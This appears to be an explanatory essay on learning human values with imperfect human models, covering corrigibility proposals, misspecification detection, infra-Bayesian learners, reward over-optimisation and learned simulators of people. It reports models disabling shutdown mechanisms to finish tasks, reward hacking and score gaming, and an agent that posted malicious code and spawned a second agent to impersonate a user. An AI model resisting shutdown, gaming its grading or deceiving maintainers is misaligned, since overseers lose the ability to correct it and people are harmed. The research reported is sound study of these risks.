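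Even when an AI's hypothesis class contains the right goal, people may not be able to correct the AI quickly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. A robot that interprets actions literally assumes that someone who wants one in each position is equally likely to start with either position, so seeing the person place a block at the side only doubles the odds that they want both there. If the robot initially gave that goal a probability of 20%, it now gives it 33% and puts its own block on top. The person has no way to get both blocks placed at the side.

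A robot that treats the first block as a deliberate signal avoids this problem. It infers that someone who wanted one of each would have started on top, so a block at the side must mean "both at the side". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But the signal only works for people who know about it. If the robot's 20% is accurate and people choose their first block without thinking of the robot, the signal-reading robot builds the wrong structure 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the literal robot. Anyone who learns the signal can still correct the signal-reading robot. This difference between people who know the signal and people who don't partly reconciles the result with Milli and Dragan's finding that it is safer to take behaviour literally.

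### Making correction a separate rule

Another reply is to make the AI's obedience independent of its beliefs about values. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey's attempted fixes did not achieve this.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* suggests giving shutdown instructions lexical priority, which means that no gain on the task can compensate for ignoring one. If obeying were instead worth 1,000 points, an AI that expected to gain 1,001 by carrying on would disobey. With lexical priority, an error in the learned values can't outweigh the instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach, proving that a small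 set of separate goals guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' one-round game. The priority must also cover attempts to prevent the instruction from being given, or the AI could avoid the button as it does in Carey's examples.

These proposals need much less knowledge of human values, but developers still have to get the AI to follow the rule. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Christiano suggests rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training, which might make corrigibility a stable trait. Results from language models are mixed. In 2025 experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

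### Erring towards obedience

Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable. In the ticket example, the assistant loses 0.1 points by asking a traveller who errs half the time instead of buying the ticket outright, and 0.4 points by overriding a traveller who never errs. If it is unsure of the error rate but confident that it is below one half, it therefore risks less by asking.

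The case for deferring is weaker if the person could be wrong more often than right, as the toddler in the car might be. An assistant that always asks also misses the chance to correct people's mistakes, and it takes up more of their time. The off-switch game includes no penalty for that time.

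## Learning with partial or multiple models of the human

An assistant that asks before every booking still has to interpret the answers, and its model of the human is probably wrong. Some researchers therefore design learners whose hypothesis class doesn't need to contain an exact model of the person. But these learners usually need more data, learn less from it or act more cautiously.

### Noticing that nothing fits

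If a person seems irrational whatever values the learner attributes to them, the learner may not have considered the right values. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built a method on this idea in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extending work they had presented in 2018. Their robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table and learns from people who guide or push it. It assumes that people care about some mix of three things: efficient movement, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. If someone is trying to keep the coffee away from their own clothes, no mix of the three explains their movements well.

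The robot uses the Boltzmann formula for whole movements, with a weight θ for each of the three features Φ:

P(movement | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(movement))

The robot infers β together with θ rather than fixing β in advance. β = 0 means that people act at random, so their movements carry no information about θ. When no value of θ fits a person's movements, the robot assigns more probability to low values of β, and its beliefs about θ change little.

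Suppose the assistant considers only "prefers direct trains" and "prefers faster trains", each by 1 point, and allows β to be 0 or 2. The traveller actually picks the emptier train, which is the direct one on five of ten trips. Under either preference, β = 0 makes those ten bookings about 77 times as probable as β = 2 does, so the assistant concludes that it doesn't understand the traveller and keeps its even odds between the two preferences. But if the emptier train is the direct one on nine of the ten trips, "prefers direct trains" with β = 2 makes the bookings about 39 times as probable as β = 0 does, and the assistant becomes confident of the wrong preference.

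Both things happened when 12 people guided the real arm. When they tried to protect the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to protect their clothes, it had low confidence in every set of weights. From a different starting position, however, some movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot treated these as clear evidence that the person cared about the laptop.

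A robot that learns from pushes has to respond at once, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the modelled features in the same way. The constant k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but twisting is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so β is low. The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to the probability that the correction concerned a feature it models.

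In a study with 12 other participants, this robot had lower regret than one with a fixed β when the corrections concerned something outside its model, and performed about the same when they concerned something inside it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with this robot, but saw no clear difference in whether it understood them. This fits the method, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction but doesn't teach it the right one.

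The evidence comes from experiments on tasks with only a few features, and Bobu and colleagues expect detection to get harder as hypothesis classes grow. A rich class contains some explanation for almost any single movement, so the robot would need to see many varied movements before every explanation failed. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether its hypothesis class is wrong or the person is careless.

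Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could then ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on with its task. Dismissing it would be dangerous if the person were trying to stop the robot. It seems safer to follow Milli and colleagues, who advise that a robot keep obeying when its model can't account for the orders.

### A model rich enough to cover the true one

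A robot that detects a misfit can tell that something is missing from its class, but not what. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead start with a class that is larger than necessary. They study what a learner has to know about the beliefs of people who rate an AI's work but may see only part of it or misunderstand it.

In this theory, a rater thinks of a trip in terms of features, such as comfort and speed, and assigns points to each. The trip's true value is the sum of these points, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rating is the same sum, but weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. A belief model specifies the features, their actual and believed strengths, and which sets of points are possible.

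Let Λ(v) be the true values that follow from a set of points v, and E(v) the ratings that follow from it. The learner's model, marked with a prime, covers the rater's model if for every possible v there is some v′ in the learner's model with

Λ′(v′) = Λ(v) and E′(v′) = E(v)

A model is complete if any two sets of points that lead to the same ratings also lead to the same true values. Lang and Forré prove that if the learner's model is complete and covers the rater's true model, then any set of points that reproduces the ratings gives every trip its true value. Because the model covers the rater's, some set of points matches both the ratings and the true values, and completeness ensures that every other set matching the ratings leads to the same values, so the learner doesn't have to find out what the rater's model is.

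Suppose a traveller values comfort at 3 points and speed at 1, and by comfort means legroom plus quiet. The assistant doesn't know this, but its model lists legroom, quiet and speed separately. That model covers the traveller's, because valuing legroom and quiet at 3 points each and speed at 1 reproduces every judgment the traveller could make.

Learning with a covering model can take more data than learning with the true one. Someone who knew how the traveller thinks would need only two ratings, such as 6 for a slow trip with legroom and quiet, and 1 for a fast trip with neither. From these the assistant learns only that legroom and quiet are worth 6 points together. It needs a third rating, such as 3 for a slow, noisy trip with legroom, to divide the 6 points between them. In general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one.

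The model also has to account for the rater's mistakes. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who rates code and overlooks a security flaw. If the rater never spots a flaw in any sample, the ratings are consistent with the rater liking flaws. If the learner knows which flaw the rater missed, one more sample in which the rater spots the flaw is enough to recover the rater's values, even though the rater still misjudges the earlier sample.

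Coverage holds if some linear formula translates the learner's features into the rater's, for both the actual and the believed strengths. Lang and Forré suggest looking for suitable features inside large AI models, though they present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments. Sparse autoencoders give the idea some support, because they use linear maps to extract human-recognisable concepts from a language model's internal activity.

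The theorem assumes that the learner knows all the relevant ratings exactly and that values are sums over features. The ratings can't prove that the model includes every feature the rater cares about. With three features and three suitably different trips, some way of assigning points to the features will fit any ratings, even those of a traveller who cares about the dining car, which the model leaves out. Engineers no longer need to know how the person's mind groups things, but their list of features must still contain everything the person cares about.

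### Hypotheses that leave something open

In Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution that gives every event an exact probability. This set, called a credal set, is closed and convex. (Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.) The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set.

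Suppose the assistant assumes only that the traveller has at least a 60% chance of picking the train they prefer each time, whatever has happened before. The probability of a direct booking is then between 60% and 100% if they prefer the direct train, and between 0% and 40% if they prefer the faster one. The traveller books the direct train 80 times in 100. Even if someone who preferred the faster train had a 40% chance of booking the direct one every time, they would book it only 40 times on average, and the chance of 80 or more direct bookings would be below one in a thousand trillion. The assistant can therefore reject the hypothesis that the traveller prefers the faster train.

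It did not need an exact choice rule to do so. The probability can vary within its range from one booking to the next, so the traveller may be careful in the morning and careless at night, or react to the assistant's earlier suggestions. Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner still finds the best policies under a condition similar to this assumption. The drawback is that the assistant learns which train the traveller prefers but not by how much.

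The assistant can also discover that its assumption is wrong. If the traveller splits 1,000 bookings evenly, the result is more than six standard deviations outside both ranges. The assistant can then reject both hypotheses and conclude that the traveller is indifferent or doesn't choose as it assumed, which a Bayesian learner with two exact hypotheses can't do.

The inference fails when a bias pushes every booking in the same direction. If the website always lists the direct train first, and the traveller books the first result 80% of the time, the assistant rejects "prefers the faster train" as firmly when it is true as when it is false. A traveller who settles into a bad habit also violates the assumption, because after the first few days they no longer have a 60% chance of choosing the better route.

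Adding a hypothesis that allows for such a bias would bring the truth into the class. But no record of bookings could count against the hypothesis that the traveller "prefers the faster train and may book the direct one with any probability". A better remedy is to shuffle the list. The same traveller would then book the direct train about half the time, and both original hypotheses would eventually fail to fit the bookings.

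### Choosing by the worst case

A credal set does not give an action a single average value, so an infra-Bayesian learner uses the lowest average in the set:

V(a) = min E_P[reward from a], over all distributions P in the set

Suppose a connection is worth 10 points if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the assistant knows only that it works between 50% and 90% of the time. The connection's guaranteed expected value is 5 points, so the assistant books a direct train worth 6. A Bayesian assistant that spread its belief evenly over the range would value the connection at 7 and book the connection instead.

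Infra-Bayesian learners can still assign ordinary probabilities where they have grounds to estimate them, and plan for the worst case on the rest. They also need a different update rule, because ordinary conditioning discards the possibilities that an observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the expected reward from those possibilities as a fixed term in the calculation, so the plan the learner would have chosen before the observation still ranks best afterward.

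Most of the recent theorems concern bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. In each round the learner chooses an option and sees an outcome. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version in which each option comes with an unknown credal set, and an adversary picks any distribution from that set in every round. Regret has a special meaning here. It compares the learner's total reward over T rounds with what the best option guarantees:

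R_T = T × V* − E[total reward]

V* is the highest worst-case value under the true hypothesis, which is 6 points per trip in the train example. The learner therefore incurs no regret for missing the 9 points per trip it might have averaged with lucky connections.

Kosoy's learner keeps total regret over T rounds to about √T for a class of problems in which the unknown constraints on outcomes are roughly linear. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, tightened this bound and developed a more general theory. For tasks with several steps, they reduced the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T. In their first example, a robot works among people. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good description of its movements and the objects it handles, but describing people requires sets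 of distributions, partly because their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier.

In this setting, several hypotheses can be true at once. If the traveller picks the better train at least 75% of the time, then "at least 60%" is also true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on the whole class earns at least roughly what the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Vague hypotheses in the class therefore need not make the learner permanently overcautious, as long as a more precise one is also true.

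Their algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a learner achieves √T regret in a reasonable time. The learner keeps a region of possible average outcomes and picks the option with the best worst case, penalizing outcomes outside the region instead of ruling them out. It repeats that option until the results show that the region is too small, then enlarges the region and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of T, which limits the regret they add. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

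The efficient case requires both the options and the outcomes to fill a ball, the higher-dimensional version of a disc. Kosoy and Pathak prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead fill a simplex, the shape formed by all the ways of dividing 100% among several possibilities. This is a problem for modelling people, since the possible probabilities of a person choosing each of several trains form a simplex. But if the learner has only a short list of options, an existing algorithm is efficient.

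All these theorems assume that the learner knows the reward function. They show how to act well among people whose behaviour is only partly predictable, but not how to learn what those people want. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that learning is harder when the reward depends on things the agent can't observe, and that excluding irreversible mistakes is then no longer enough to make learning possible. The 60% example shows how credal sets might help infer values, but the bandit theorems don't cover it.

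A general guarantee for environments outside the learner's class is further off. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which predates the bandit results, described the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian learners as "pretty weak", but said the theory was plausibly a step towards better ones. Its examples show how badly ordinary Bayesian learners can do. In one, an agent's observations spell out a promise in Morse code that it will get a long reward if it keeps taking the worse action until a certain turn. When that turn comes, the agent gets no such reward, and a new promise names a later turn. If the agent's prior gives enough weight to such promises being kept, it may comply for a substantial part of its life, even though it could learn every environment it considers.

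### What caution costs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a small infra-Bayesian agent to measure how much it loses by planning for the worst. The agent chose repeatedly between two options, one giving 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the option that gave points more often also had some chance of losing 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent started with a probability that its world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated risky and safe as two possibilities without probabilities. The table shows the median regret, measured against an agent that knows which world it is in.

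| Share of worlds that were risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right prior | Bayesian agent that expected 1% risky worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 (its prior was right) |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent that knew the odds, and far better than one that had the odds reversed. In the mostly safe worlds, its caution raised the median regret about a hundredfold. The comparison with the wrong prior favors the infra-Bayesian agent, since few engineers would assign a 1% probability to something that happens 99% of the time. The true world was also always among the possibilities the agent considered.

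Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent against a predictor, a simple version of an overseer who anticipates what an AI will do. One box held 1 point, and a second held 10 points only if the predictor had predicted that the agent would leave the first box alone. The agent took only the second box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. But the agent was given the rules and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so the test required no learning.

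Some critics think that worst-case reasoning suits human values badly, because people don't normally assume that everything outside their control will go as badly as possible. For example, a traveller might value a working connection at 10 points, think it works about 70% of the time, and prefer it to a direct train worth 6. An assistant that plans for a worst case of 50% would book the direct train. To make it book the connection, engineers would have to score a working connection at more than 12 points, which is more than the traveller thinks it is worth. People would then find it harder to check what the AI had learned about their values.

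This is a good objection to choosing by the worst case, but not to using credal sets to draw inferences. The assistant that rejected "prefers the faster train" didn't have to value any trip pessimistically to do so. It could learn the traveller's preference with credal sets and still weigh risks as the traveller does, although the regret theorems would no longer apply to it.

### Physicalist Superimitation

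*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines a way in which infra-Bayesian hypotheses might support value learning itself. Kosoy calls the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and described it in 2023 as "currently informal", so it is a plan for a theorem and not yet a theorem. To superimitate someone is to pursue their goals better than they do. The "physicalist" part refers to the AI's hypotheses, which concern what computations the universe is running, not just what the AI itself will observe. The simplest version has four steps:

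1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents in it, using a mathematical measure of how agent-like a computation is.
2. Identify the user among them, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
3. Infer that user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to score outcomes under that hypothesis.

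Kosoy suggests identifying the user by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room where one person reads everything it prints and a camera shows it that person's reactions, no other agent affects the AI and is affected by it as directly. The AI would imitate the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing their preferences, unlike the assistant that advertised the bus tour.

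Kosoy hopes to guarantee that the AI approximately maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI would start from those beliefs and add evidence that the user doesn't have, so using them is less of a handicap than it may sound. Kosoy argues that anyone choosing an AI to run would, from their own point of view, rationally choose one like this.

A general theory of agents would replace the human model, so engineers wouldn't have to list people's biases. But the theory would have to fit people, and important parts of it are missing. It is unclear what counts as a person's inputs and outputs. They might be light on the retina and muscle movements, signals at the edge of the brain, or even an inner monologue. The physicalist framework also constrains values in a way that Kosoy herself calls "bizarre", and she has not settled whether this constraint should apply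 to human values. The four steps describe what the AI should optimise, but nobody knows a feasible algorithm for doing it.

The proposal doesn't aim to make the AI corrigible either. Kosoy considers corrigibility an unnatural concept that is hard to formalise, and is fairly pessimistic about approaches that rely on it. If the AI identified the wrong agent as its user, or inferred the wrong utility function, people might not be able to correct it.

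## Whether approximate human models are good enough in practice

Developers already train AI systems with models of humans that they know are wrong. The value lost as a result, called regret, depends on how large the errors in the learned reward function are, where they occur, and how hard the AI optimises that function.

### Close everywhere or close on average

Suppose the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every action in every situation. With a discount factor γ, the errors along any course of events add up to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is ε/(1 − γ). The AI's chosen policy can therefore look better than it is by at most that amount, and the best policy can look worse than it is by at most the same amount. If the AI finds the policy with the highest learned value, then

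regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most 100 points. With ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 2 points. The bound holds in any environment, including a new one, where the learned reward is within ε of the true reward.

Developers can't check every situation, so they usually measure the average error on a sample. Suppose the booking assistant scores every ordinary trip correctly, and the best one is worth 0.9 points. One trip in 10,000 in its data is a phantom connection, which a website still sells although the second train no longer runs. The assistant gives that trip a score of 1 when it is worth 0, so the average error is only 0.0001. If the error were that small on every trip, the total regret would be at most 0.02 points. But if the phantom connection is always on sale, an assistant that picks the highest-scoring trip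 books it every time and loses 90 points in total, which is everything the traveller could have had.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in general, low training error does not guarantee low regret. Low average error is enough only if the data cover every option well. If each option makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is δ, the error on any one option is at most δ/p, so the regret is at most 2δ/(p(1 − γ)). When the rarest option is one trip in 10,000, guaranteeing a regret of at most 2 points requires an average error of one in a million. If an option never appears in the data, p is zero and the bound is infinite.

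In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies a related problem in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good outcomes are. If they learn about one another by random sampling, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with the number of possible situations, because the situation that matters may be so rare that it takes that many samples to find it. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, is "globally inevitable" in large tasks.

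The proof uses a worst case, and it concerns reaching agreement rather than inferring values from behaviour. But it still applies in one respect to the phantom connection, which a random sample of 10,000 trips would miss 37% of the time, while someone who searched for discontinued trains might find it quickly. Nayebi similarly advises developers to focus on the situations where mistakes are most dangerous rather than cover everything evenly. The paper also proves that the communication needed can grow in proportion to the number of objectives, which Nayebi takes as a reason to agree on a short list of values.

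### How harder optimisation turns a small error into a large one

The harm from the phantom connection depends on how widely the assistant searches. Suppose it draws N trips at random from the same mix as its data and books the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. Researchers measure how hard this method optimises by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one, which they usually calculate as log N − (N − 1)/N.

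| Trips compared (N) | KL divergence, in nats | Chance of booking the phantom connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |

A wider search also finds better ordinary trips, so the traveller benefits at first and loses later. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern, called reward over-optimisation, in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its judgments, and optimised against those. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell.

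The same thing happens with a newer training method, in which an AI judge marks each answer against a list of criteria such as "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap judge to train a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak.

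A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not have made the two scores move in opposite directions. But the stronger judge is also an AI model, so its scores only estimate how good the answers were. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, which made shortcuts less reliable and reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. Developers could also stop training at the peak, but to find it they would need the stronger judge, which costs twenty times as much.

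More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which answers' true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the AI learns from M comparisons and its policy stays within a KL divergence of K from the original, the average reward can rise by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)})

This assumes that every comparison is relevant to every question; otherwise the limit is lower. With 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000, the limit is 5.2, and doubling the first figure to 7.6 would take about a trillion comparisons. Developers should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M, because optimising harder adds nothing to the possible gain and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

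Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a large reward model in place of people, and the best gains followed it closely. In some tests, the large model's choices matched the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Limited data therefore restricts how far developers can optimise even when the human model is correct. With real raters, errors in the human model restrict optimisation further.

Optimising an imperfect reward harder doesn't always make the results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so a wider search does no systematic harm. Errors are dangerous when they favour answers the search is likely to find. In one case the paper describes, a changed prompt raised the score for an AI's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the AI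 to imitate the expected wording, but the AI became no more precise at identifying defects.

Developers can correct some of these errors by collecting new feedback on the AI's current behaviour. After one complaint about the phantom connection, the assistant could learn to avoid it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model this way slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

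### Why rough models have worked so far

In the 2023 talk, Dragan acknowledged that a small error in the wrong place could be catastrophic, but thought better human models would probably still lead to better rewards. The guarantee behind this requires log-concavity, which Dragan said is probably not true of people, "but almost". Dragan also hoped that researchers could use large AI models' understanding of human behaviour to build better human models. Dragan's argument is a good reason to improve human models, but it doesn't establish when a model is good enough to optimise against.

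Language models are the strongest practical evidence that a rough human model can be good enough. Developers have trained many of them with the Bradley–Terry formula, which models people's preferences imperfectly, and the resulting chatbots are useful to many people. But the formula is only partly responsible for this success. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse points out that language models learn mainly by imitation, and that developers restrict the reward optimisation that follows. Fine-tuning on examples, or just prompting, can give similar results. The chatbots' success is therefore evidence that a rough reward function can improve a policy that is already good, as long as the policy doesn't change too much.

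Skalse expects reward functions to matter more when developers want AI to do things people don't yet know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play. To invent new strategies and play far better than all of them, it needs something like a reward to maximise. So a learned reward function is most useful for tasks that require behaviour very different from the AI's training data, where developers have the least evidence that the function is accurate.

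### Learned simulators of people

Researchers have begun to build the kind of human model that Dragan hoped for. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. When Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. Those losses are equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64% and 57%, respectively. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

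Centaur also predicted behavior well in experiments outside its training data. It had been trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and in a version about magic carpets its loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a psychological model. In a game with three options, when a similar game in its training data had only two, its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the psychological model. It predicted answers to logic questions better than the original Llama did, although its training data included no experiments on logical reasoning.

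Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that these predictions come from understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people's choices best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J. On all four, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the psychological models did. On two, it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding suggest that it exploits statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

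However, Centaur predicted choices better with the original instructions, so it was not ignoring the context. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, says in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that tests on four tasks don't refute the wider research programme but do shift the burden of proof.

A planning AI has to predict whole sequences of human choices, which is harder than predicting the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting Centaur play games on its own. In one game, the first option pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People learn to switch, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the first option. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice would be right in most rounds, so it could score well on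 average without ever predicting the switch.

In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on the same kind of game and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. The two groups compared different statistics, so whether Centaur passes depends partly on which features of human behaviour a simulator has to reproduce.

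A simulator may also be useful for research before it can stand in for an individual. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice using participants simulated by Centaur, and the paper reports that such theories can generalise to real people. A personal assistant has the harder task of predicting one particular person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave language models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers. The models did better for people whose scores were near the middle of the range, and often gave moderate scores to people at the extremes.

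Di Cursi and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better. But their results show why average accuracy can be misleading for a simulator of people, as it was for the learned reward. Suppose most travellers would pay about 20 euros to avoid a change of trains, but one in a hundred has trouble walking and would pay 200. A simulator that predicts 20 euros for everyone is wrong by less than 2 euros on average, yet an assistant relying on it would badly misjudge the travellers who care most.

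Even a perfect simulator, like an exact copy of the traveller, would not separate people's values from their mistakes. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) makes the related criticism that Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition".

A value learner needs a model that predicts behaviour from values, and Di Cursi and colleagues tested something similar by giving the models a personality profile instead of posts. GPT-4 was the best at turning the profile into consistent answers, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. That is mildly encouraging, but the questions in a questionnaire are fairly directly about the traits in the profile. Bookings depend less directly on values, since they also depend on what the traveller noticed, believed and had time to compare.

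### What each side thinks is at stake

The case for approximate models is strongest for systems like today's chatbots or the booking assistant, whose developers limit optimisation and can fix mistakes after people complain. One phantom booking spoils a trip, but the traveller can get a refund and the developers can retrain the assistant. For such a system, a human model is good enough if it makes the product better than the alternatives and its worst errors are tolerable.

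In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano explained that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and people would be unable to stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

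Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who organises the lectures, think training on human ratings teaches an AI to get high scores instead of helping people. Field adds that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge during a safety evaluation. It then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the maintainer to accept the code. This is evidence that an AI can pursue success at people's expense, but it doesn't show that a wrong model of human choice was the cause.

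According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. The experiments on over-optimisation support the concern behind this forecast, that the scores an AI is optimised for can keep rising after its work has started to get worse. They can't confirm the forecast itself, since they involve small models and falling benchmark scores.

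The same rough model can therefore be good enough in one use and not in another. An assistant that compares ten trips almost never books the phantom connection, so its developers could watch hundreds of bookings without seeing a problem. If they then let it compare 10,000 trips, with the same reward function and the same average error, it would book the phantom connection more than half the time. Complaints would soon reveal this mistake, but they would come too late if people can't undo the first serious mistake.
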